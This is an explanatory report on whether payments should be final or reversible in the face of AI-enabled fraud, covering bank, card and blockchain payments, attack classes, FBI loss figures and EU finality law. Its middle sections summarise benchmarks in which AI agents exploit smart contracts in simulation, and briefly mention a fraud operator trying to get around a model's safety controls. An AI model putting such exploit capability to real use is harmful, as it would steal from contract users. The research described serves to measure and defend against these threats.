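# Final or Reversible Payments: Designing Payment Systems to Withstand AI-Enabled Fraud

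## What makes a payment final or reversible

A payment system is the set of rules, firms and computers that carries money from a payer to a recipient. Banks run some of these systems, and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard run others. Blockchains, which arrived with Bitcoin in 2009, have no single firm keeping the accounts. Each system must determine whether a payment can be undone. If payments are final, recipients can rely on what they receive and nobody can rewrite the accounts. Other systems permit reversal, which is any undoing of a transfer that takes the value back from the recipient's side. Reversal gives defrauded payers a way to recover their money, but dishonest payers can also use it to keep both the goods and the money.

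In unauthorised fraud, someone makes a payment without the account holder's consent, perhaps with a stolen password. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending the money. In a push payment, the payer's bank sends the money out, whereas in a pull payment, such as a card purchase, the recipient's bank draws it. A bank may spot and block an impostor's payment, but *Combating Authorized Push Payment Scams in Fast Payment Systems* (Toh, 2024) points out that one ordered by the real customer will most likely go through. In first-party fraud, a customer falsely claims to have been a victim in order to get a refund.

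AI-enabled fraud is fraud of any of these kinds in which AI lowers the cost of attacks or raises their number, speed or persuasiveness. The crime may be old. Fake invoices worked before language models existed, but with AI one person can now send thousands, each tailored to its reader.

A fraud victim's options depend a good deal on how they paid. Suppose a buyer orders a £400 bicycle from an online shop that a fraudster set up last week.

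### A bank transfer

In Britain the buyer would probably use the Faster Payments System, which moves money between bank accounts at any time. Pay.UK, which runs the system, sets out the steps in *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), a guide for payment providers (banks and other firms that send or receive payments for customers).

The buyer types in the shop's account details, and a service called Confirmation of Payee checks the name entered against the name on the account. This catches some frauds, but not those where the criminal has opened an account in the fake shop's name. The buyer can still stop at this point. After pressing send, the buyer loses the right to cancel almost immediately, because under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* a payer may not revoke an order after the payer's provider has received it, except by agreement. If the payment is scheduled for a later date,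 the buyer can cancel until the end of the business day before.

At this point the buyer's bank can still stop the payment. It checks that the buyer has the money, and it may hold the payment to investigate possible fraud or money laundering. Pay.UK expects banks to hold only a small percentage of payments, and it lets each bank choose its fraud checks. Once the bank passes the payment to the central system, nobody can revoke or recall it. The receiving bank then has a few seconds to accept it, accept it with a delay, or reject it. Pay.UK expects that bank to have checked, at a minimum, that the account exists and can take the money. The buyer learns the outcome within about 15 seconds.

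At this point both customers' balances have changed, but no money has moved between the banks. Monzo's *How do bank payments work* (2016) follows a £50 transfer through the same system and shows that the banks have only exchanged electronic messages by this stage. The money moves at settlement, which normally happens three times each banking day, when the banks pay one another the net difference through accounts at the Bank of England. On a Saturday, then, the fake shop can spend £400 that the buyer's bank will not hand over until Monday at the earliest. The receiving bank can allow this because every settling bank has to set aside cash to cover the most it may owe; a bank with a limit of £50 million keeps at least £50 million in a separate account. In FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, money moves between the two banks before the recipient's bank credits its customer,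 according to the Wisconsin Bankers Association's *The Federal Reserve's FedNow® Service Offers New Payment Options*. The difference matters mainly to the banks, which in the British system are briefly in debt to one another.

A bank can sometimes return money after a payment is accepted. If the receiving bank discovers that a payment was fraudulent and cannot make the money available to its customer, it may send the money back within one to three working days. The return is a new payment that refers to the original, which stays on the record. Pay.UK's *How Faster Payments work* states that customers cannot cancel a payment they have sent, but it also mentions Credit Payment Recovery, a common procedure that banks follow for payments sent to the wrong account by mistake. Neither method helps much if the recipient has already moved the money.

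### A card payment

A card payment involves the buyer, the shop, the shop's bank, the card network and the cardholder's bank. The British Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021) describes the sequence. The website sends the card details to the shop's bank, which forwards a request through the network to the cardholder's bank. That bank checks, among other things, that the buyer has the money and that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen, then approves or declines the payment. It may also ask the buyer to prove who they are.

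Approval lets the sale go ahead, but the shop has not yet been paid. Its bank collects the day's transactions and submits them in batches. The shop's bank and the customer's bank then exchange data to work out who owes what (clearing) and pay what is owed (settlement). The shop usually gets its money one to several days after the sale. If its bank suspects fraud before then, it can still withhold the money, whereas a thief who receives an instant transfer can spend it within seconds.

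A card payment can still be reversed after it settles. If the bicycle doesn't arrive, the buyer can dispute the payment, and the cardholder's bank can start a chargeback, a reversal under the card network's rules. Those rules make the shop's bank liable for such disputes, so it bears the loss if the shop has failed or vanished. The bank that let the fake shop into the system therefore has a reason to check new merchants carefully.

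### A blockchain transfer

A blockchain is a shared record of transfers, with copies kept on many computers. It groups transfers into blocks and ties each block mathematically to the one before. Sending money from an address requires a valid signature made with its private key, a secret number, and anyone who has that key can spend the money.

*Bitcoin* (2008), by Satoshi Nakamoto, whose identity is unknown, described the original version. The buyer's software signs an instruction to pay the fake shop's address and broadcasts it. Computers on the network collect new transfers into a block and compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and very little to check. The winner sends its block to the others, who accept it only if every transfer in it is valid and spends coins that haven't been spent before. They show acceptance by starting work on the next block. A new block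 appears about every ten minutes.

Before signing, the buyer can back out. Between the broadcast and the block, the buyer might still get a conflicting transfer of the same coins in first, and whoever builds the block can leave the payment out. Afterwards, undoing it means redoing the puzzle for that block and for every later one, and overtaking the rest of the network while it keeps adding more. Nakamoto worked out the odds. Let *p* be the probability that honest computers find the next block and *q* the probability that the attacker does. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind ever catches up with probability (q/p)^z if *p* is greater than *q*, and with certainty otherwise. Since the recipient cannot see how far a secret rival chain has got, Nakamoto treats the attacker's progress as a Poisson variable with mean λ = zq/p, and the probability of a successful rewrite after *z* blocks becomes

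P = 1 − Σ (from k = 0 to z) of [λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!] · [1 − (q/p)^(z−k)]

An attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has about a 20% chance of reversing a Bitcoin payment after one block and about a 0.02% chance after six blocks, or roughly an hour. With 30% of the computing power, the attacker still has nearly an 18% chance after five blocks, and the recipient has to wait 24 blocks, about four hours, for the chance to fall below 0.1%. With 45%, the wait is 340 blocks, more than two days. A Bitcoin transfer therefore has no single moment when it becomes final, and the recipient has to decide how low the risk must be before relying on the payment.

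Many later blockchains, including Ethereum, have dropped the puzzle and rely instead on validators, operators who lock up coins as a deposit, propose and vote on new blocks, and can lose the deposit if they cheat. Blockchain payments can also involve other parties. A layer-2 network is a separate, cheaper network that processes transfers itself and posts records of them to a main blockchain. A stablecoin issuer is a company that creates tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. A governance council is a small group whose members can use their keys together to pause a network or change its code. Each of these may be able to intervene, whereas with Bitcoin the buyer has nobody to call. If the buyer had paid in a dollar stablecoin, for instance, the issuer might have been able to freeze the tokens at the fraudster's address. Who could have stopped a payment therefore depends on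 more than whether it went over a blockchain.

### Three meanings of finality

Finality, in the strict sense, is the point after which nobody can undo a settled transfer under the system's own rules. On a blockchain, this depends on whether anyone can alter the record. Legal finality is the point, fixed by law, after which a court or the administrator of a bankrupt bank will not unwind the transfer. Practical finality is the point after which nobody is going to get the money back, whatever the rules and the law allow.

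A payment's formal finality often doesn't match whether the money can be recovered in practice. Wires carry a strong presumption of finality, but Patrick McKenzie's *Finality does not exist in payments* describes how banks undo a large wire sent to the wrong place. An employee telephones a counterpart at the receiving bank, and the two agree within minutes to reverse it. The sending bank then signs a "hold harmless" letter, promising to cover any loss if a court later objects. Bitcoin is a more extreme case, since the US government recovered part of the coins stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 without anyone altering a block. Fraud victims usually have the opposite problem. They may have an excellent legal claim against the thief, but Toh calls recovery of the funds "highly unlikely, if not impossible", because the thief has the money within seconds and the victim discovers the fraud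 much later.

Recovery means getting the stolen funds back from the thief, or stopping them before the thief can spend them. Reimbursement means paying the victim with someone else's money, and the thief may keep what was stolen. The difference may not matter to the victim, but it matters to a system's designer because reimbursement alone moves the loss to a bank or its other customers and leaves the fraud as profitable as before. Pay.UK separates the two, using Credit Payment Recovery to retrieve misdirected payments and a separate claims system to handle reimbursement for APP fraud. Where neither works, the victim bears the loss. Toh reports that in 2023 customers of the three largest banks in Zelle, an American person-to-person network, disputed more than $206 million of transfers as scams, and that the victims bore over 80% of the losses. Toh adds that consumer protection law in most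 countries covers only unauthorised payments.

### What an unalterable record proves

The computers that accept the buyer's Bitcoin payment check that the right key signed it and that the coins were unspent, but not whether the bicycle exists, why the person holding the key signed, or whether that person owns the key. A thief's payment with a stolen key, a deceived buyer's payment and an honest purchase all leave the same kind of entry. A bank's log has the same limits. It can prove that the customer pressed send at 3:02, which the customer usually doesn't dispute, but not whether someone deceived the customer into doing so.

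Nakamoto's calculation shows that the design's computing work protects the recipient of a payment. The attacker in this calculation is a payer who buys something and then tries to redirect the payment to himself. Even if he wins the race, he can only take back money he recently spent. Each new block strengthens the recipient's protection, even when the recipient is a criminal. Tamper resistance prevents a real kind of theft, but not the kind a deceived payer suffers.

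### The arguments for and against irreversible payments

Nakamoto argued that banks and card companies cannot offer completely irreversible payments because they cannot avoid mediating disputes between buyers and sellers. The cost of mediation raises fees and makes very small payments not worth processing. Sellers also cannot get an irreversible payment for something they cannot take back, such as an hour's work. Because any buyer might reverse a payment, sellers have to be wary of all of them, ask for more personal information than the sale needs, and accept some fraud as unavoidable. Nakamoto proposed payments that would be computationally impractical to reverse, with escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, for buyers who wanted protection.

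Nakamoto's argument holds up well as an account of first-party fraud, but the part about escrow is less developed, at a single clause. Escrow also brings back a trusted intermediary, and it protects only payments that both sides agree to route through it. The fake bicycle shop would refuse escrow or suggest a service it controlled.

Banks argue that instant transfers should be irrevocable. The Atlanta Fed's *How do you say irrevocable* (2023) names finality and certainty as the benefits, and cites The Clearing House, which runs the American RTP network, for the view that irrevocability makes immediate, final settlement to the recipient possible.

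McKenzie argues that final payment is mostly a fiction, and thinks that is good. He describes finality as closer to a probability, which depends on the system that carried the payment, the facts of the transaction, the relationship between the parties and the governing law. In his account, payment systems sell predictability about how disputes will end, and they compete on it. A business choosing between a wire transfer and American Express is choosing, among other things, how easily the payment can be reversed. The economists Charles Kahn and William Roberds also treat finality as a matter of degree, and see its rules as a way of deciding who bears the loss when someone fails to pay. They class card payments as generally more final than cheques, while McKenzie uses cards as his example of payments that are not final, so how final a payment seems depends heavily on what it is compared with.

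McKenzie's best argument is historical. In the late 1990s, it was unclear whether people would ever pay strangers over the internet. Card reversibility, with some help from regulation, meant that buyers did not have to judge the seller, because buying from an unknown website carried about the same risk as buying from a familiar café. Only then was there enough money online to test whether online commerce could survive fraud. This account is plausible, but McKenzie offers it as an industry insider, without data. His wire transfer example also applies better to errors than to fraud. Hold harmless letters work because both banks act in good faith and the money is still in the receiving account, whereas a thief moves it on through mule accounts (accounts for receiving stolen funds and passing them on).

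Nakamoto worried about buyers who cheat sellers, and McKenzie about buyers who cannot tell which sellers are honest. Which worry deserves more weight depends on who cheats more often and who can better absorb the loss. A shop with thousands of customers can raise its prices to cover some fraud, while someone who pays a fake bank official may lose their savings in one transfer. AI can help both kinds of cheat, by producing a convincing fake shop or a convincing false complaint about a real one. But payers have traditionally protected themselves by paying attention, and that is becoming less effective. Toh warns that even vigilant consumers may fail to detect scams as fraudsters use technology to make them more realistic.

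Some of the industry has already moved away from strict irrevocability. The PIE task force's *Enhancing Cross-Border Payments* (2026), by payment firms and industry bodies working on the G20's programme for international payments, asks for a mechanism to hold fraudulent transactions and potentially reverse them. The task force says this is hard to do between countries because differing privacy laws make it difficult for providers to share data, and providers lose track of mule accounts once the money leaves. Even a bank with full legal power to reverse a payment at home may therefore be unable to trace the £400 once it has gone abroad.

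## Listing the AI-enabled attacks a payment system must withstand

Being able to reverse a payment helps only if someone discovers the fraud while there is still money to recover. Whether that happens depends on the attack, so a designer should decide which attacks to plan for before choosing between final and reversible payments. The five classes to consider are deceiving a payer, taking over an account, exploiting a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules), gaining administrative control of a system by deception, and making false refund claims.

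AI can change the cost of each attempt, the number of attempts, how persuasive they are, the time from first contact to the transfer, and the time from the transfer to cash-out, when the thief turns the money into something nobody can take back. A rough break-even condition ties most of these together. An attempt pays when

s × k × V > c

where *s* is the chance that it succeeds, *V* the amount stolen, *k* the share that the thief cashes out before anyone intervenes, and *c* the cost of trying. AI mostly lowers *c* and raises *s*. A payment system's designer has more influence over *k*, and some over *V* through transfer limits. When *c* falls close to zero, thieves can afford to go after people and programs that were never worth the trouble before.

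### Deceiving a payer

An employee of a multinational engineering firm in Hong Kong wired about $25 million to fraudsters after what looked like a routine video call with senior executives. The faces and voices on the call were fake, and the money was beyond recovery by the time anyone noticed. CNN reported the case in February 2024. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives the sum as HK$25 million, or $3.2 million, but the CNN headline it cites gives $25 million, so the lower figure is probably a currency error.

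The employee was entitled to send the money, so checking passwords or signatures would not have helped. Fraudsters had been posing as company bosses by email for years. Many people would have recommended seeing and hearing the boss as a defence against those emails, but AI removed that defence. In an earlier case, which Forbes reported in 2021, fraudsters cloned an executive's voice and persuaded a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates to approve $35 million of transfers, even though the manager had spoken to the real executive before.

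Jagtiani and colleagues report that older wire frauds took two to three days of emails and trust-building, whereas deepfake frauds often finish in under 90 minutes and sometimes reach the transfer 10 to 30 minutes after first contact. These times come from a survey of deepfake detection methods and a Deloitte report, so they are better used as a guide than as averages. The paper also cites Europol's finding that criminals will pay $16,000 for a custom deepfake. At that price, a thief who expects to steal $25 million breaks even if one in about 1,560 attempts succeeds.

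Volume matters more in low-cost scams. Investment scammers use AI to run thousands of conversations at once, each worded for its target, and add fake videos of celebrities or company heads. AI helps less with cashing out, because the thief still needs mule accounts or a route into cryptocurrency, and how fast money moves through either depends on the payment system.

### The FBI's count of AI-related losses

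The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first to include AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of the just over a million complaints it received and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The averages below are losses divided by complaints.

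| Crime type | Loss, AI-related complaints | Loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $893 million | $20.9 billion | $39,900 | $20,700 |
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | $30 million | $3.0 billion | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | $33,900 | $44,700 |
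| Romance and similar fraud | $19 million | $929 million | $30,400 | $40,100 |

The total is almost certainly too low. It includes only complaints that mention AI, and victims are less likely to notice AI when the fake is good. The FBI takes the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment fraud and $8.6 billion in all investment fraud as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* suggests that most victims couldn't recognise it. That may be right, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how many of the other scams used AI.

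The figures also do not establish how much of the losses AI caused. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme would presumably count, even if the thief never used a model. A romance scammer who used a chatbot might have succeeded without one. The average loss in AI-related complaints is nearly double the general average, but much of that difference comes from the large share of investment fraud among them. In romance and technical support fraud, AI-related losses are smaller than usual. There are no figures from an earlier year to compare with.

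Greater use of AI does not necessarily increase total losses. In Britain, APP fraud cases fell by 20% in 2024 and losses fell by 2%, to just over £450 million. Jagtiani and colleagues credit the banks' investment in detecting and interrupting payments. A designer can reasonably treat $893 million as the least that American victims reported losing in frauds where they saw or suspected AI.

In the FBI's breakdown, cryptocurrency featured in $659 million (74%) of the $893 million, compared with 54% of all reported losses. A bank's power to reverse its own transfers will do little for a victim whose money has already left the banking system.

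### Taking over an account

In an account takeover, the thief makes the payment. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $76,500 per complaint. The victim often unknowingly helps by giving a login or one-time code to a caller who claims to be from the bank. The same call could therefore lead to unauthorised fraud if the thief makes the payment, or authorised fraud if the thief persuades the victim to make it. The thief's choice between the two may decide whether the victim is legally entitled to a refund.

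The security company Rapid7 recovered material from a server behind one such campaign, which it named Operation ASTERIX. The operator checked in bulk which accounts existed on cryptocurrency platforms, sent emails that created fake support cases, and then placed automated phone calls that referred to details in those emails, so that the emails and calls made each other more believable. Counterfeit wallet apps collected the victims' seed phrases, lists of words that anyone can use to regenerate a wallet's private keys. The operator also used AI to help write the software and tried to get around a model's safety controls. AI mainly made the tools cheaper to build, so the operator could make more attempts without more staff.

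Attackers can also exploit a company's own payment procedures. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. A company's bank has difficulty telling a fraudulent payment from a real one when it has gone through the company's normal approval process.

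Attackers can move stolen money out of an account very quickly. The FBI has seen account takeovers that sent 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks over ACH, the American network for batched bank transfers. An ordinary script can do this without AI, but the victim's bank still has to contact all the receiving banks at once, and any of them may be slow to respond.

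### Exploiting a smart contract

The evidence on AI-enabled attacks is best for smart contracts, because researchers can copy a blockchain, let a model attack the copy, and measure how much it steals in dollars. Smart contracts also have no employee who might question a withdrawal. If the code permits it, the blockchain treats it as valid, even if the programmer never intended to allow it.

In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in a joint project of Anthropic and the research programme MATS. It contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025 on three blockchains. For each contract, the researchers made a private copy of the blockchain at a chosen block and gave an AI agent the contract's code and balances, programming tools and a large sum in the chain's currency. The agent had an hour to find a flaw and use it to take money, and succeeded if it ended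 with at least 0.1 units more of that currency than it started with. The researchers valued the takings at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft and kept each model's best result from eight tries.

Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulation. Some of the models' training data could have included reports of the real thefts from these contracts, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that thieves exploited after the training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or 56%, and took up to $4.6 million in simulation. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money.

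Every one of these contracts had a flaw that someone had already found, but a real attacker has to look for one. The researchers therefore also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on simulated copies of 2,849 live contracts with no known flaws. They chose recently deployed tokens on one blockchain with published code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade. The models found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total. Scanning all the contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218. Since only about one contract in 1,425 had a usable flaw, the average theft had to bring in more than $1,738 to be profitable, and the two flaws averaged $1,847.

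That is a thin margin, but it should grow. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers could skip unpromising contracts, and that the amount of text a model must process to carry out a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude. Four days after the agent found one of the two flaws, a real attacker independently used it to steal about $1,000.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, updated the test in May 2026 with 12 thefts that came to light after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not released generally, succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Since Opus 4.5, the amount successive Anthropic models took had doubled every 0.7 months, or about three weeks. That trend is a poor basis for forecasts, because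 12 contracts hold a limited amount of money and the total jumps when a model first exploits one that holds a lot. One of the 12 was Truebit, from which real thieves took $26.44 million, according to The Record. If Mythos Preview took as much, that contract supplied about three quarters of its total.

In June, a larger test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), assembled 541 past thefts on nine blockchains and used 200 of them to test exploitation. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation at an average cost of $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37 per case, or about $74 for all 200. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek V4 Pro, and no company can withdraw it from a thief who has done so. However, Huang and colleagues told the agents which function was flawed and what kind of flaw it had, so these sums measure how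 well a model turns a known weakness into a theft. When the agents had to find the flaw themselves, the best one scored 37.5%.

The agents were worse at repairing contracts than at attacking them. The best overall configuration scored 23.4% on patching, where the agent had to block the theft without breaking legitimate use. Also, only 153 of the 541 contracts were designed so that their code could be replaced. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) adds that an attacker's agent can test its own exploits and discard the failures, while a defender still needs people to check what an agent reports.

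### Comparing the simulations with real thefts

Models can now do much of this work, but the largest thefts in the first half of 2026 mostly happened in other ways. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026), from a company that sells blockchain security, lists four thefts above $100 million. Thieves took $290 million from KelpDAO, $285 million from Drift, and $282 million from one wealthy holder through social engineering (manipulating a person). The fourth was at DSJ Exchange, whose operators stole $150 million. The ten largest cases made up 84% of all losses, which implies a total of about $1.39 billion. Drift, the wealthy holder and DSJ account for more than half of that total, and none of the three thefts depended mainly on the kind of coding flaw that SCONE-bench tests for.

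The simulations match real events better for small thefts. Beosin counted 33 attacks on outdated contracts on BNB Chain, the successor to Binance Smart Chain, each taking between $10,000 and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even the smallest took several times the $1,738 break-even from 2025. Beosin says that attackers use AI tools to scan old contracts in bulk. An abandoned contract with a little money in it used to be fairly safe because no skilled thief would spend a week on it, but cheap scanning removes that protection.

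Larger cases may be coming. Halborn, another security company, reported indications that a thief used an AI assistant to take more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer in 2025. These indications don't prove that the thief used AI, and someone who can already find a flaw like the one in Balancer's code might need AI only to work faster. Keeping a contract's source code private may not help much. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, found $36.7 million in thefts from contracts with unpublished source code, according to an article that the exchange LCX reposted. The article also includes a warning that attackers use language models to reconstruct the logic of such contracts.

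Beosin's figures suggest that much more money is lost through people who hold keys or run platforms than through flawed code. A designer who reads only the benchmarks would miss this and put most of the budget into checking code. Scanning one's own contract is still worth doing, since it costs a few dollars.

### Winning administrative control by deception

In every payment system, some people can do things that customers cannot, such as raise limits, change code, approve withdrawals or reset passwords. An attacker who deceives one of them gets access to everyone's money at once. The Drift theft was an attack of this kind.

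Attackers can gain access to a company's systems by getting hired. The FBI describes applicants who use fake voices in online job interviews, where their lip movements sometimes don't match the sound. Their aim generally appears to be access to private computer networks. Victims reported almost $13 million in losses from employment scams involving AI in 2025, but that figure is a poor measure of the danger because the theft may come much later and through a different crime. North Korea reportedly sends thousands of workers abroad to get remote technology jobs under false identities, and the FBI has seen some of them use their access to steal data and help other criminals. Jagtiani and colleagues, citing IBM, also mention fake voices in calls to contact centres and deepfakes in internal help desk chats.

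AI makes it easier to keep up a false identity and submit more job applications, and a live deepfake gets an impostor through an interview that would once have exposed them. AI probably does little to shorten this attack, because gaining trust inside a company can take weeks or months. Once attackers have control, though, they can make transfers within minutes that look as if the system's own managers ordered them. If managers can reverse payments, an attacker might steal that power too.

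### Making false refund claims

False refund claims are first-party fraud, so the attacker is usually a genuine customer. AI can write a different complaint for every order and fabricate evidence, such as a photograph of a broken item. This makes each claim more convincing and almost effortless to produce, but the claimant still needs an account with a purchase on it, which limits the number of claims more than in the other classes of attack. The attacker cashes out through the refund, which the payment system itself delivers.

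False refund claims are poorly measured. The FBI's list of crime types has no entry for them. The nearest is non-payment, where a seller ships the goods and never gets paid, but the FBI combines it with non-delivery, where a buyer pays and gets nothing, so the 56,478 complaints in that category come from both cheated sellers and cheated buyers. Many false claims probably never enter any fraud statistics, because a shop that believes the customer just records a refund.

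Deceived payers report their losses with dollar totals and striking stories, while merchants may record false refund claims as ordinary returns. A designer choosing between reversible and final payments will make refunds too easy if they count only what victims report.

### A checklist for each attack

For each class of attack, the designer should write down who notices the theft, how soon, and where the money is by then. The answers should be specific to the system, with times given in minutes or days, and should come from the system's own past cases where it has any.

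Victims often do not notice the fraud. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them did not know it was a scam. If a payment system relies on victims to report fraud, the reports may take months to arrive.

The table has starting answers, mostly inferred from the cases above, for the designer to replace.

| Attack | Who notices? | How soon? | Where is the money by then? |
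|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a payer | A colleague, relative, bank or police officer, often before the payer does | Hours for a fake executive, months for a fake investment | In mule accounts, abroad or in cryptocurrency |
| Taking over an account | The account holder or the bank's monitoring | Minutes with transfer alerts, days without | Spread over as many as 50 or more accounts at several banks |
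| Exploiting a smart contract | The operators or anyone watching the blockchain; perhaps nobody, if the contract is abandoned | Minutes to days | At the thief's address, or already exchanged for another token |
| Winning administrative control | The operators, once funds leave | Minutes after the theft, but long after the deception began | At addresses or accounts that the system's own managers appear to have approved |
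| Making false refund claims | The seller, if anyone | When the dispute arrives, or never | With the customer, who may also have the goods |

The last column needs the most care for blockchain payments. In *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, Molly White describes a thief who immediately exchanged the stolen tokens for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and sent it through Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where funds came from. No issuer can freeze ether, so the answer "in stablecoins, which the issuer can freeze" would have been correct only until that exchange.

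## Checking what the law already makes final

After working out where stolen money is likely to be, a designer needs to know whether the law lets anyone take it back. Most large payment systems operate under statutes that fix when a payment becomes final. Legislators wrote these statutes mainly to deal with bank failures, and a designer who reads "final" as "the victim has no claim" will give up more chances to recover money than the law requires.

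### How one bank's failure spreads

Suppose three banks, Alder, Birch and Cedar, exchange payments through a system that settles at 4 p.m. At 9 a.m. Alder's customers send £100 million to customers of Birch. Later that morning Birch's customers send £90 million to Cedar's, and Cedar's send £70 million to Alder's. Each bank credits its customers straight away. Netting, which replaces the separate debts with one balance per bank, leaves Alder owing £30 million, of which £10 million is owed to Birch and £20 million to Cedar.

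At 2 p.m. a court declares Alder insolvent and appoints a liquidator, whose job is to collect as much as possible for Alder's creditors. Without special protection, the liquidator may try to cancel the £100 million Alder sent while still demanding the £70 million Cedar owes.

| Bank | If the netting stands | If the liquidator cancels Alder's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Owes £30 million | Is due £70 million |
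| Birch | Is due £10 million | Owes £90 million |
| Cedar | Is due £20 million | Is due £20 million, if Birch can pay |

Birch now has two hours to find £90 million. If it has only £60 million available, Cedar receives £60 million and still owes Alder's liquidator £70 million, so Cedar is £10 million short when it expected to be £20 million up. Birch has also credited its customers with Alder's £100 million, and some of them will have spent it. If Birch cannot get the money back from them, it has to claim against Alder's estate. If the creditors eventually receive 40p in the pound, Birch loses £60 million.

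Settling each payment immediately does not solve the problem on its own. Some countries used to have a "zero-hour" rule, under which an insolvency declared at any time of day took effect from the previous midnight. Under that rule, even if the three banks had settled every payment within seconds in central bank money, the 2 p.m. court order would still cover Alder's 9 a.m. payment. Birch would have to hand back £100 million after using most of it to pay Cedar, leaving it £90 million down, as in the right-hand column. Checking at 9 a.m. would not have protected Birch, because no court had yet declared Alder insolvent.

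Finality law binds the liquidator to the netted figures. Alder's estate still owes £30 million, which in a system like Faster Payments would come from the cash each settling bank sets aside.

### The moments that count in EU law

The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), usually called the Settlement Finality Directive, gives this protection to systems that a member state has designated. A system normally needs at least three participants and common rules. Since a 2024 amendment, payment firms and electronic money firms can take part in designated payment systems alongside banks.

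Under Article 3, a payment order binds everyone, including the liquidator, if it entered the system before the insolvency proceedings opened. Under Article 6, proceedings open when the court or authority hands down its decision. Article 7 bars retroactive effects, so the zero-hour rule cannot apply. Alder's 9 a.m. payments therefore stand, and nobody may unwind the netting. An order that enters at 2.05 p.m. and is carried out on the same business day is binding only if the system's operator can prove that it neither knew nor should have known of the insolvency when the order became irrevocable. An order that enters the next morning is not protected.

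Article 5 prevents participants and third parties from revoking an order after a certain point. This protection against a sender who changes their mind is separate from the protection against the liquidator, which begins when the order enters the system. The system's rules set the timing of both, subject to any conditions in national law, and the directive does not require them to coincide. A system could therefore let an order enter at 9 a.m. and make it irrevocable at 9.30, after a fraud check, without exposing it to the sending bank's insolvency in between. However, the recipient could not safely rely on the money until 9.30.

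International standards leave room for this too. Central banks and securities regulators published the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures in 2012 as guidance for systems whose failure could endanger others. Under Principle 8, settlement should be final by the end of the day the payment is due, and preferably during the day or in real time. A system should also define when settlement is final and when participants can no longer revoke a payment. Principle 8 does not require a customer's payment to become irrevocable within seconds. That speed comes from the rules of instant payment systems and, in the EU, from a 2024 law requiring instant payments in euros to arrive within ten seconds.

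### The proposal to replace the directive

In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a replacement for the directive, the Settlement Finality Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Each state now writes the directive into its own law, so one state may protect an order that another does not. The Commission's 2023 review found that the directive worked well and needed no major overhaul, although it noted the problems these differences cause and the effects of new technology.

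The 1998 text was written for ordinary bank accounts. The proposal would extend its definitions to distributed ledgers such as blockchains. A payment order could be an instruction signed with a cryptographic key, an account could be a decentralised record, and firms that validate transactions could be participants. If a network of computers runs the system, one undertaking must be legally liable for its operation. A payment network that a bank or stablecoin issuer operates on its own blockchain might meet that condition, but Bitcoin could not, because no company runs it and no country's law governs it.

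Article 21 of the proposal would require a system based on a distributed ledger to guarantee "deterministic and legally enforceable finality moments". Blockchains like Bitcoin would have difficulty meeting this requirement because the chance that their ledger is rewritten never quite reaches zero. But the same article would allow the European Banking Authority to draft standards on how final settlement could work where finality is only probabilistic.

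The European Central Bank (2026) supported the regulation in its formal opinion of 9 April but asked lawmakers to separate the legal requirements from the technological ones here. That seems the right fix. A rulebook could make a payment legally final after, say, six blocks, despite a small remaining technical risk, provided it also named who would bear the loss if the record changed afterwards.

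The bank also pointed out that the proposal's definition of a business day fits badly with systems that never close. An order like the one at 2.05 p.m. can get protection only if it goes through on the business day of the insolvency, and in an instant payment system it isn't obvious when that day ends. The proposal also leaves national laws to decide when ownership passes. The central bank concluded that system operators could only record what national law provides, so the proposal may unify finality less than its title suggests.

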